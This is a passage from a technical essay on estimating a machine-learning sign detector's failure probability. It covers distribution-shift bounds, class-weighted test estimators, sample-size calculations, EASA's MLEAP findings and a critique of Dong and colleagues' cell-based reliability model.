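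Nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from samples without further assumptions, so Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a narrower distance d. This considers only sets of inputs on which two classifiers of the chosen type can disagree. Let h be the detector and h* the classifier of the same type with the lowest combined error under old and new conditions, and call that combined error λ. The proof then takes three steps:

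R_new(h) ≤ R_new(h*) + Pr_new(h and h* disagree)

≤ R_new(h*) + Pr_old(h and h* disagree) + d/2

≤ R_new(h*) + R_old(h*) + R_old(h) + d/2 = R_old(h) + d/2 + λ

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. But they can also disagree when h is right, and the bound counts those cases too. The next step replaces the actual change in disagreement with the largest possible one, and the last step allows for errors that may never coincide with a disagreement. Each step can loosen the bound, so the terms on the right limit the new error without dividing it into parts. A large λ means that no classifier of this type does well under both the old and new conditions, not that concept shift caused a large part of the rise. Checking whether λ is large requires labelled data from the new conditions.

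Estimating d from samples adds a further allowance that depends on the classifiers' VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. With 20,000 unlabelled images from each airport, a VC dimension of only 100 and a 0.1% chance of error, the allowance is about 1.3, which makes the bound useless. Neural networks usually have a far higher VC dimension.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound with separate terms for shift and for limited data. They use "generalization error" for the excess of a model's loss over the lowest loss that any permitted model could achieve in the new conditions. Write J_old and J_new for the lowest achievable losses. For ordinary training:

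excess loss ≤ L · W + (J_old − J_new) + statistical error

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the old data would have to move to become the new data. L is the most the loss can change per unit of that distance. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of training examples grows, but more images from the old airport cannot reduce the shift term L · W.

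The bound can be exact. Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and z is the data. If z was always 1 during training, the best decision is x = 1. If z then moves to 1.3, the loss rises from 0 to 0.3, which equals L · W because L is 1 and W is 0.3. In general, L · W is only an upper limit on the harm from the shift. The bound also does not apply directly to a failure probability, because zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite L for continuous inputs.

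Li and colleagues use their bounds mainly to compare two methods of robust training. Distributionally robust optimisation trains against the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, so the shift term includes only the distance beyond that. Robust satisficing allows a somewhat higher training loss to get a smaller multiplier than L. Both methods add a penalty that grows with the protection. In their analysis, distributionally robust optimisation is preferable when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction, and robust satisficing can be preferable when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. A move to a foggier airport may well be an example of the second case.

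Conversely, a model retrained for the new airport may do worse at the old one. *TRACE* (2026) bounds the change in error on the original distribution when one model replaces another. The bound's four terms are the generalisation gap of each model, a measure of how much the model changed and a penalty for covariate shift. In experiments, a simplified score based on the last two terms correlated strongly with the actual loss of performance. The score could help developers decide which replacements need more testing, but the bound again comes from the triangle inequality, so its terms do not split the change in error into parts.

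### When the old figure still holds

Whether a shift invalidates R depends on the period and places that the operating distribution averages over. Suppose the abnormal share at the old airport is 10% in the three winter months and 3.3% in the other nine, with equal traffic throughout, so the yearly average is 5%. The detector's error is 0.132 in winter and about 0.097 in the rest of the year, which averages to the original 0.106. A foggy January is a shift relative to July but not relative to this yearly distribution. The R(r) of 0.030 already includes January's failures, so the assessor does not need to correct it.

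Meeting a safety objective on the yearly figure does not guarantee that it holds for someone who flies only in winter. If it has to hold for such an operator, the assessor needs a separate operating distribution for winter, for which R is 0.132 and R(r) is 0.060.

A lasting rise in the yearly abnormal share to 10% makes the old R obsolete, because the operating distribution has changed. If the error rates within the two classes stay the same, the assessor can keep the old test results and put the new share into the partition formula.

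If the error rate on normal images has also risen, updating the share is not enough. The old normal images no longer represent the ones that arrive, so the assessor needs new labelled images from the new conditions.

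## Estimating each part from test data

If R(r) is defined as the probability that an input is abnormal and the model gets it wrong, an assessor with labelled images from the right conditions can estimate it from the empirical risk, as Pai hoped. The empirical risk already includes those failures, so the assessor only has to count them separately. The paired definition takes more work, because the assessor also needs the detector's output on an undisturbed version of every abnormal image it missed. Counting misses cannot give the worst-case error, which depends on a search for damaging disturbances.

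### The two estimators

Let n_A and n_N be the numbers of abnormal and normal test images, and m_A and m_N the numbers the detector misses. The estimates are the error rate in each class times the share of that class in use:

R̂(r) = π · m_A / n_A = 0.05 × 600 / 1,000 = 0.030

R̂(g) = (1 − π) · m_N / n_N = 0.95 × 1,520 / 19,000 = 0.076

If the test images are a random sample from operation, developers can estimate π from the test set, and R̂(r) simplifies to 600 / 20,000. The longer form also works when developers have collected extra abnormal images or have a better value of π from another source.

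### Conditions on the test data

The test images in each class must be a fair sample of that class in use, or the assessor must reweight them to match. The detector misses 70% of signs in fog and 45% in glare. In use, 60% of abnormal images show fog and 40% show glare. If the developers collect 500 images of each, the estimated abnormal error rate is 0.575. Weighting the fog error rate by 0.6 and the glare error rate by 0.4 gives the correct rate of 0.60.

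A poor match can matter far more than that. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. Their conclusions do not bind EASA. One of their models transcribes air traffic control radio. Its word error rate was 11.43% on Airbus's own test recordings and 91.05% on public recordings with other accents, equipment and airport names. Each figure may be a good estimate for its own operating distribution. According to the project's summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, none of the tools the researchers tried could directly measure how representative a dataset is, so this condition still depends on expert judgement.

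The labels must be correct. If a fraction λ of the labels in a class is wrong, the measured error rate for that class is off by at most λ. Fifty wrong labels among the 1,000 abnormal images could therefore shift the estimate of 0.60 by 0.05, and collecting more images with the same labelling method would not help. The MLEAP researchers encountered this problem when they tested how small disturbances affected a heart-rhythm classifier. Several of the recordings that proved unstable had apparently been mislabelled.

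The estimates also depend on someone sorting the images correctly into normal and abnormal. Suppose 100 abnormal images end up in the normal class, and the detector misses the sign in 60 of them. If the assessor takes the abnormal share from the same sorted images, R̂(r) falls to 540 / 20,000 = 0.027 and R̂(g) rises to 0.079. The total stays at 0.106, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Whoever sorts the images should not see the detector's answers, because knowing that the detector missed a sign may tempt them to call a slightly hazy image abnormal.

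The test images must be independent of one another, which neighbouring video frames are not. They must also be independent of the model. This fails if developers try many versions of a detector on the test set and keep the best one, because they are then selecting partly for luck.

The remaining condition is that the assessor knows the abnormal share. This is often the least well supported of the five conditions. The effect of an error in that share on the estimates is easiest to judge once the sampling error is known.

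### How many images are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of an average of n independent losses, each between 0 and 1:

Pr(|estimate − true value| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The assessor chooses a margin t and an acceptable probability δ that the estimate will miss the true value by more than t. The right-hand side must then be at most δ:

2 · exp(−2nt²) ≤ δ

2nt² ≥ ln(2/δ)

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

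To estimate the abnormal error rate to within 0.05, with a failure probability δ of 0.001, the assessor needs 7.601 / 0.005 = 1,520.2 abnormal images, or 1,521 after rounding up. If only 5% of images are abnormal, the assessor would have to draw 1,521 / 0.05, or about 30,400, images at random to get that many on average. A sample of that size will contain fewer than 1,521 abnormal images about half the time. Drawing about 33,000 would make a shortfall very unlikely.

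The existing test set has 1,000 abnormal images, which gives a margin of 0.062. Halving the margin requires four times as many images, whereas cutting δ to a tenth requires only about 30% more. A margin of 0.05 on the abnormal error rate becomes a margin of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 on R(r).

Dependence between images can make these figures invalid. Suppose the 1,000 abnormal images come from 83 approaches to a sign, with about twelve frames each, and the detector tends to see or miss the sign for a whole approach. The assessor should treat each approach as one observation. The share of frames missed in an approach lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality still applies, but n is now 83 and the margin is 0.21. Approaches on the same foggy morning may not be independent either.

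Selection between versions is easier to correct for. If the developers use the test set to choose among ten detectors, dividing δ by ten covers all ten at once and raises the required number of abnormal images from 1,521 to 1,981. This works only if the ten versions were fixed before anyone saw the test results.

### Exact binomial limits

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the losses. When each image is either a hit or a miss and the images are independent, the number of misses has a binomial distribution, and the assessor can calculate limits from it directly. The upper limit is the highest error rate at which the probability of getting the observed number of misses or fewer is at least δ/2, and the lower limit is the lowest error rate at which the probability of getting that many or more is at least δ/2.

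| Quantity | Estimate | Hoeffding limits | Exact binomial limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, abnormal | 0.600 | 0.538 to 0.662 | 0.548 to 0.650 |
| Error rate, normal | 0.080 | 0.066 to 0.094 | 0.074 to 0.087 |
| R(r), counted among all images | 0.030 | 0.016 to 0.044 | 0.026 to 0.034 |
| R | 0.106 | 0.092 to 0.120 | 0.099 to 0.113 |

Each row uses δ = 0.001. If an assessor relies on two rows together, the probability that at least one is wrong can be up to 0.002. With exact limits, about 1,100 abnormal images are enough for a margin of 0.05, whatever the error rate.

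The difference between exact and Hoeffding limits is greatest for rare failures. The Hoeffding limits for R(r) are as wide as those for R, although R(r) is less than a third of R. If a much better detector missed none of the 1,000 abnormal images, its exact upper limit would be 0.007, the solution of (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.001. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.059. An assessor should therefore use exact limits wherever the images are independent, and keep Hoeffding's inequality for cases such as the twelve-frame approaches, where each observation is a fraction.

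### Collecting more of the rare class

Drawing 30,000 images at random to obtain 1,500 abnormal ones is wasteful. The developers could instead use stratified sampling, fixing the number of images for each class and sampling at random within each class. They could then reach a margin of 0.05 for both error rates with 1,521 images of each class, or 3,042 in all.

The empirical risk of such a test set is not an estimate of R until the assessor reweights it. Take a set of 10,000 abnormal and 10,000 normal images with the same error rates as before. The detector misses 6,000 of the former and 800 of the latter, so the unweighted empirical risk is 6,800 / 20,000 = 0.34. Each image should count in proportion to its share in use divided by its share in the test set, which is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for an abnormal image and 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for a normal one:

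R̂ = (0.1 × 6,000 + 1.9 × 800) / 20,000 = 0.106

The equal split cuts the Hoeffding margin for the abnormal error rate from 0.062 to 0.019, but it makes the estimate of R slightly less precise. When π is known, the standard error of that estimate rises from 0.0020 to 0.0026, because R depends mostly on the normal images and the equal split includes fewer of them. The estimate of R is most precise when the number of images in each class is proportional to the class's share times √(e(1 − e)), where e is the class's error rate. For the sign detector, this gives about 1,740 abnormal images out of 20,000, not very far from the 1,000 in a random sample. Stratified sampling is therefore useful mainly for estimating R(r).

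EASA's summary of the MLEAP project describes a trade-off between a dataset that represents operation faithfully and one that covers rare cases well. This trade-off may be unavoidable for training data, but weighting largely removes it for test data. A test set can include many abnormal images if the results are weighted to match how often such images occur in operation.

Weights cannot make up for images that nobody collected, and they can magnify noise. If a condition makes up 10% of operation but only 20 of 20,000 test images, each of those images gets a weight of 100, and one extra miss raises the estimate of R by 0.005.

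### An uncertain abnormal share

Suppose the assessor uses a share that is too high by Δ. The total then moves by:

(π + Δ) · e_A + (1 − π − Δ) · e_N − [π · e_A + (1 − π) · e_N] = Δ · (e_A − e_N)

For the sign detector this is 0.52 · Δ. The effect on R(r) is 0.60 · Δ, and R(g) moves by 0.08 · Δ in the opposite direction.

An error in the share π changes R(r) by a much larger percentage than R. If the true share is 0.08 and the assessor used 0.05, R should have been 0.122 instead of 0.106, a rise of 15%, and R(r) should have been 0.048 instead of 0.030, a rise of 60%. R(r) is proportional to π, so any percentage error in π produces the same percentage error in R(r).

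With exact limits and 1,000 abnormal images, the sampling margin on R(r) is about 0.0026 if the share π is known. Uncertainty about π adds less than this only if π is accurate to about 0.004. An assessor who estimated π by sorting random images from operation would need about 32,000 images, but would not have to run the detector on them or check its answers.

Weather records are easier to obtain, but they give the proportion of hours with fog, which may differ from π, the proportion of images with fog. If an airport has fog 5% of the time and half as many aircraft taxi per hour in fog as in clear weather, only about 2.6% of images will show fog.

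### Artificial disturbances

Developers who lack real images of fog can add artificial fog to clear ones. They can make as many matched pairs of clear and foggy images as they like, so they can also estimate the paired R(r). But the software's settings determine how often each density of fog appears, and benchmarks such as ImageNet-C weight every severity level equally by convention.

The following invented example tests the sign detector at five levels of artificial fog. The table compares the benchmark average with the averages for two airports where the fog levels occur at different rates.

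| Fog level | Error rate | Benchmark weight | Airport with dense fog | Airport with light fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.595 |

The benchmark figure is too high for one airport and too low for the other. An assessor can still use the five separate error rates, combining them with the right weights for any airport.

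Artificial fog may also be easier or harder for the detector than real fog, and no weighting corrects that. A comparison with real images helps, but 200 of them give a Hoeffding margin of 0.14, so they can reveal only a large difference. An experiment from the MLEAP project gives some reason not to treat altered images as real ones. Researchers trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and added slightly rotated and shifted copies to the training data. The loss on unaltered test images was lowest with 40,000 copies among 100,000 training images, and rose again as they added more. They attribute the rise to the growing mismatch between training and test data.

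### From test disturbances to real ones

Often the assessor does not know how common each fog level is in use, but can say that none is much more common there than in the test. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, prove a bound that applies here. They compare the true distribution of disturbances, D, with a reference distribution u that is uniform over a box B, such as all combinations of fog density and glare up to fixed maximum values.

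They make two assumptions about a given input. Inside the box, no set of disturbances is more than M times as probable under D as under u. (They write M as a constant times the volume of the box.) And the true disturbance falls outside the box with probability at most ε. Let A be the set of disturbances that make the model fail. Then:

P_D(A) = P_D(A inside B) + P_D(A outside B) ≤ M · P_u(A) + ε

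Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most φ in use requires a failure rate of at most (φ − ε) / M under the reference distribution.

The same argument works for the five fog levels. The benchmark gives each a weight of 0.20 and the largest real weight at either airport is 0.30, so M is 1.5 and ε is zero. The bound is 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96, against actual error rates of 0.70 and 0.595. An assessor who has the separate error rates can do better by finding the worst mixture that the assumption allows. This gives the three worst levels a weight of 0.30 each and the next worst the remaining 0.10:

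0.30 × (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70) + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.77

The simple bound works better when failures are rare in the test. A failure rate of 0.01 under the reference distribution becomes at most 0.015.

It also works better with few dimensions. If several independent quantities describe the disturbance, and the most likely value of each is 1.5 times as probable as under the uniform distribution, M is 1.5 to the power of the number of quantities. That is 2.25 for two quantities but about 3,300 for twenty, and an image has thousands of pixels. Zhou and colleagues avoid this for linear classifiers by considering only how far a disturbance shifts the margin, the right answer's lead over a rival. The disturbance then has one dimension per rival answer.

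M and ε are hard to know because they describe the distribution the assessor is unsure about. Zhou and colleagues set the edges of the box from half of the disturbed examples and checked the result on the other half. Their assumption also rules out any single disturbance having a positive probability, because a uniform distribution over a continuous box gives every point a probability of zero. Strictly, this excludes one of their own tests, which used a fixed list of 200 prompt formats. It would also exclude a camera if most of its images have no fog at all, so an assessor should apply the bound to the abnormal images alone.

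Zhou and colleagues experimented only with language models. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, then changed the layout of the prompts or added typos, markup and invisible characters. They kept only combinations of task and model where the model did well on the original prompts and noticeably worse on the altered ones. An example counted as certified if its margin was large enough to guarantee a correct answer for at least 90% of altered versions.

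The models were nearly 100% accurate on altered prompts for certified examples, but few examples qualified. With Hoeffding's inequality, at most 12.4% of examples qualified on average for any model and type of alteration. After the researchers corrected the models for the average shift that alterations cause in their scores, the best figure was 31.0%.

To extend the guarantee from certified examples to new ones, Zhou and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality again. If s of m independent examples are certified, then with probability at least 1 − ψ:

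accuracy on altered inputs ≥ (1 − φ) · max(0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / (2m)))

They had 200 examples per task and kept 15% of them for this step, so m was 30. With ψ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.25. More than a quarter of the examples must therefore be certified for the guarantee to be above zero, and even if all were certified it could not exceed 68%. The best average guarantee they report, using a less conservative inequality and the corrected model, is 42.8%, which would allow a failure rate of 57%.

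A larger sample would remove much of that loss. The formula also requires the disturbance to be independent of the example. This is doubtful for a camera, because glare depends on the aircraft's heading and therefore on which sign it is approaching.

### Generalisation bounds compared with a test set

A bound on the error that needed no test images would avoid most of these difficulties, and the EASA project tried to find one. Its researchers calculated bounds from learning theory for six networks that classify clothing into ten types. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer. A network that gave all ten types equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. The actual gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4.

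Before training, the bounds on this gap ranged from 1.8 to 62,218. After training, when the researchers could use the networks' real parameters, they ranged from 1.2 to 147. None was small enough to be useful. The researchers then designed a network with about 425,000 parameters, down from 8.3 million, which brought two of the bounds below 1 but reduced test accuracy from 91% to 89%. One of those two bounds, 0.54, comes from a theorem for convex losses, so it does not strictly apply to such a network.

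The other bound was 0.8. The researchers add a training loss of about 0.2 and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss is below 1. For a safety assessment this has to become a failure probability. Whenever the network is wrong, it has given the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Hence:

error rate ≤ expected loss / 0.693 ≤ 1 / 0.693 = 1.44

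A limit of 1.44 is useless here because a probability cannot exceed 1. The network misclassified 11% of the 10,000 test images, and from this Hoeffding's inequality gives a much better limit of about 0.12 on the true error rate, with the same confidence.

The researchers also examined a bound that uses validation data, but rejected it because it grows with the number of candidate models, which they took to be practically infinite. This seems too pessimistic, because there is only one candidate if the developers fix the model before they look at the validation data. For 20,000 images and δ = 0.001, the bound then adds only about 0.013 to the measured error.

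In its summary, EASA is more favourable to the theory, saying that bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. A camera-based detector is likely to be deep, so the test set is the better source of evidence for the sign detector, as long as the test images represent the conditions at the airport.

### Measures that carry over

An assessor can use any measure that is an average over images within each class. The error rate is one, and on this test set it is also the false negative rate. Another is recall, the proportion of signs found, which here is one minus the error rate. Recall is 0.40 on abnormal images and 0.92 on normal ones, so:

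overall recall = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.894 = 1 − 0.106

If some images had no sign, the weights for recall would have to be shares of the images with signs. Precision, the proportion of reported signs that are real, does not combine in this way, because its denominator depends on how often the detector reports a sign. Word error rate counts inserted words as well as missing and wrong ones, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability.

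The robustness tests in the EASA project mostly produced a different kind of figure. In one test, software tried to prove that a network's answer would stay the same if the brightness of every pixel changed slightly. It succeeded on 1,212 of 1,312 images for changes of one brightness level, but on only 157 for changes of two levels. The network may be vulnerable on some of the other 1,155 images, while for others the software's approximations may have been too coarse to produce a proof.

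A stable result can also be wrong. The researchers checked a detector of aircraft damage on 48 images. It had marked 105 areas and classified 61 of them correctly, but all 105 results were stable under changes of one brightness level, including the 44 wrong ones. A certified radius, the size of disturbance up to which an answer provably stays the same, has both weaknesses, since it contains no frequencies and can be large for a wrong answer.

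The project also tested the damage detector on 522 images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and brightness. Performance dropped sharply, and the detector was not robust to motion blur or extra brightness for either type of damage. These results are useful to the developers, but the amounts of distortion are image filter settings. The results cannot contribute to R(r) until someone measures how often inspection cameras produce that much blur.

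The test of the speech models came closer to being usable, because an assessor can measure speaking rate in real radio traffic. Both models performed fairly well until the recordings were about 25% shorter than the originals. An assessor who knew how often each speaking rate occurs in use could weight the results accordingly, but would still get a word error rate. To get a failure probability, the assessor would have to count messages with at least one error that matters for safety.

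An attack success rate has no such route into R(r), because no sample of ordinary operation shows how often attackers will try.

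## Building a failure probability from local robustness tests

Most robustness tests examine the neighbourhood of one input at a time and don't measure how often such inputs occur. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) test a classifier in many small regions of the input space. They weight each result by how often an input falls in that region, then sum the weighted results to estimate R. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* contains the first version of this model, which grew out of the safety framework in which Zhao and colleagues split R by its origin in learning.

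### From cells to a total

Divide all possible inputs into m cells that do not overlap. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ the model's error rate within that cell. Then:

R = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ

This is the partition formula with m classes instead of two, and it is exact for any choice of cells. The difficulty is in estimating the terms. Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on a dataset from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, where each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and the model has to assign it to one of two classes. They proceed in four steps:

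1. Cut the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of length 0.004.
2. Estimate each pᵢ from the recorded points. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hump on every point and averages the humps into a density. The density at the centre of a cell, times the cell's area of 0.000016, gives pᵢ.
3. Draw random points inside each cell, run the model on them, and take the share of wrong answers as eᵢ.
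4. Multiply pᵢ by eᵢ for each cell and add up the products.

Step 3 counts wrong answers rather than changes in the model's answer. Dong and colleagues use the term astuteness for the probability that the model gives the correct label to a random input from a region, so eᵢ is one minus the astuteness of cell i. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust, but its astuteness is zero in any cell where the images show something else.

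To count wrong answers, the assessor needs the correct label for every random point, and nobody has labelled those points. The method therefore gives each cell the label of the recorded points inside it. This works only if the whole cell has a single correct label, so the cells must be smaller than the distance between classes. In the Siemens data, the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so no cell with sides of 0.004 can contain both. (Distance here means the larger of the two coordinate differences.)

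The closest pair in a sample may be further apart than the closest possible pair, so this estimate can be too large but never too small. If a cell turns out to contain points with different labels, Dong and colleagues set its error rate to 1.

For real image datasets, they cite evidence that the distance between classes is several times the disturbance size usually used in robustness research. This may not hold for the sign detector in fog. An image of a sign in very dense fog may be almost identical to an image of the same fog with no sign, and then no practical cell size would put the two in separate cells. The developers could not estimate the distance between classes from the present test set, because every image in it has the same label.

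### Estimates below the test error

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens data and two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Plain average of eᵢ | Estimate of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

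The estimate for the Siemens data is higher than the plain average because the class boundary runs through the middle of the square, where errors are common and the weights are large because inputs are common too. But all three estimates are below the test error, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues explain that models for such simple data are much more robust than image classifiers, and that their method relies largely on evidence of robustness.

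This does not really explain the gap. If the test points come from the operating distribution, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of R, which the weighted sum is also supposed to estimate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 100 test points, the probability of eight or more errors would be about two in a million if the true rate were 0.0083.

The labels are a more likely reason. Many cells contain no recorded points, and for these the method takes a vote among the model's own answers to random points in the cell. If the model is wrong on 90% of such a cell, the vote picks the wrong label and the method records an error rate of 10%. With two classes, the recorded rate for an empty cell is:

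recorded eᵢ = the smaller of eᵢ and 1 − eᵢ

A cell that the model gets entirely wrong therefore counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, but concede that this is a strong assumption if the model fails badly in some regions, which are the ones an assessor most needs to find.

The method may also underestimate the probability of failure in cells that do contain data. In the Siemens example, the recorded points are the training set, which the model has learnt almost perfectly. All three estimates lie between the training error and the test error, as expected if the method mostly tests the model near points it has already seen. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the model has to make predictions across large areas with no labelled points nearby.

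The published confidence limits cover only sampling error in pᵢ and eᵢ, so wrong labels do not widen them. The upper limit for the Siemens data is also inconsistent with the paper's formula and results table. The published limit, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.004899, hardly above the estimate of 0.004891. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.0088 with the table's variance of 0.000004. Either the table lists standard deviations in the variance column, or the calculation left out a square root.

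### Images and the compressed feature space

The method cannot cover the whole input space for images. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness range into just two parts would give 2^784 cells, or about 10^236.

Dong and colleagues therefore test regions around known images only. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can turn those numbers back into an approximate image. They use 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the density of the data in this compressed space. Each image, once rebuilt from its compressed form, becomes the centre of a region in which every pixel may change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They then pick k regions at random, estimate the error rate in each, and combine the results using the densities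 as weights wᵢ:

R̂ = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Failures within a region can be so rare that random sampling is unlikely to find one. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The method keeps the 10% of samples closest to a wrong answer, generates new samples like them, and repeats. If the samples kept after six rounds are all wrong answers, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

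A network with ordinary training had an estimated error rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ around one MNIST digit, although verification software could not prove that the region around that digit contained no errors. A worst-case measure would have to treat the region as possibly unsafe, but the region adds almost nothing to R.

| Network | Test error | Estimate of R |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.0005 |
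| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimate of R by more than two thirds, so the networks rank differently in the two columns. The estimate assumes that images in use carry random noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times the noise in the *PRBench* experiments. If a real camera produces that much noise, an assessor should prefer the adversarially trained network. If the camera's images look like the test images, the estimate of 0.3152 is far too high and ordinary training is better.

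Adversarial training did not always improve the estimate. In a trial with a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, the training reduced the detector's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss of accuracy this large can make the model less reliable overall.

The MNIST estimates have a different problem, in that they are about 50 and 120 times lower than the test errors. Dong and colleagues attribute this to very uneven weights, since a plain average over the same regions gave an estimate for the ordinary network that was above its test error.

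The weights probably count frequency twice. Each image in the dataset supplies one region, so if the dataset is a random sample from operation, common kinds of image already supply more regions than rare ones. Weighting by density then favours the common kinds again. The sign detector's test set has 1,000 abnormal and 19,000 normal images. If the two kinds took up equal volumes of the compressed space, the normal images would be 19 times as dense, and the abnormal images' share of the total weight would be:

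(1,000 × 1) / (1,000 × 1 + 19,000 × 19) ≈ 0.0028

The correct share for abnormal images is 0.05. With an error rate of 0.60 on these images, density weighting would reduce their contribution to R from 0.030 to about 0.0017. Density weights are right for cells that evenly cover the whole space, as in the two-dimensional examples, but regions around randomly sampled images need a plain average.

For images, the first version of the model instead divided the compressed space into cells and tested those with the highest estimated probability. For an MNIST network with the same training error (0.0051) and test error (0.0235), its estimate was 0.0365, about 77 times the later version's. An assessor cannot rely on a figure that depends so much on the details of the method.

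The rebuilt images are also only approximations, and in a case study with a simulated underwater vehicle their backgrounds were blurred. An autoencoder might likewise smooth away the faint outline of a sign in fog, or make it clearer, and the detector's errors on the rebuilt image would then be poor evidence of its errors on the original.

### A split by the centre of each cell

Dong and colleagues do not divide R into parts, but their sum makes it easy to do so. Sort the cells by whether the model is right at the centre:

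R(r) = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ over cells where the centre is correct

R(g) = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ over cells where the centre is wrong

R(r) then consists of failures on inputs close to one the model gets right, and R(g) consists of failures on inputs close to one it gets wrong.

For the sign detector, let each of the 20,000 test images be the centre of a region with probability 1/20,000. The detector misses 2,120 of these images. Suppose it also misses 90% of the slightly disturbed versions of them. It finds the sign in the other 17,880 images, but for 4,000 of these some small change would make it miss. Suppose that a random small change does so 5.3% of the time, a figure chosen to leave R unchanged:

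R(r) = 4,000 / 20,000 × 0.053 = 0.0106

R(g) = 2,120 / 20,000 × 0.90 = 0.0954

R = 0.0106 + 0.0954 = 0.106

This R(r) is part of R because it weights the 4,000 vulnerable images by how often random changes cause a miss, whereas the boundary error of 0.20 counts each one in full.

The R(r) of 0.0106 excludes most fog failures, because a detector that misses a sign in thick fog will usually miss it at the centre of the region too, and those failures count towards R(g). Sorting the same failures by kind of input gave an R(r) of 0.030, nearly three times as high. An assessor who reported 0.0106 as "the robustness part" could easily mislead a reader who expects it to cover fog.

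The split also depends on the position and size of the cells. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of a cell. If the centre lies in that 40%, all the cell's failures count towards R(g), and a small shift of the grid may move them to R(r). Only cells that contain both right and wrong answers can contribute to R(r). As the cells shrink, the total probability of such cells normally approaches zero, so R(r) approaches zero and R(g) approaches R. The assessor therefore needs a physical reason for the cell size, such as the measured noise of the camera. The distance between classes sets only an upper limit on that size.

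Dong and colleagues summarise their own view in an informal equation, reliability = generalisability × robustness. With the centre of each cell as the reference point, generalisability is the probability of a correct centre, 0.894. Robustness is the probability that a disturbed version is also correct, given a correct centre:

0.894 × (1 − 0.0106 / 0.894) = 0.8834

The actual probability of success is 0.894. The product omits cases where the detector misses the sign at the centre but gets a disturbed version right, which have a probability of 0.106 × 0.10 = 0.0106. The product is therefore a lower bound on reliability, and it is exact only if a disturbance never corrects a wrong answer. A sum like Pai's does not have this problem.

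### What the estimates assume about use

The method estimates pᵢ from recorded data, which must represent the inputs met in operation. Training data often do not, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each class, however often each class occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data, adding simulated examples or updating the density during operation. Estimating pᵢ does not require labels, so an airport could record thousands of camera images without anyone labelling the signs. This is probably the model's main practical advantage over a plain test set. But the density may be too coarse. In the Siemens example, the humps have a width setting of 0.2, 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimate cannot show differences between neighbouring cells.

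Within each cell, the method assumes all inputs are equally likely. This may be adequate for sensor noise, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation, such as a change in lighting, may follow other distributions. In their image experiments, the assumption means each pixel changes independently. A cloud passing over the sun darkens nearly all the pixels together, but the chance that a random sample from the cell darkens all 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 1 in 2^784. The samples therefore almost never include this kind of change, even when it is small enough to stay inside the cell.

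Dong and colleagues checked their estimate against 100,000 random samples for CORONET, a model that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients, and the two agreed. This agreement supports the calculation, but it does not show that real patients' data vary as the samples do.

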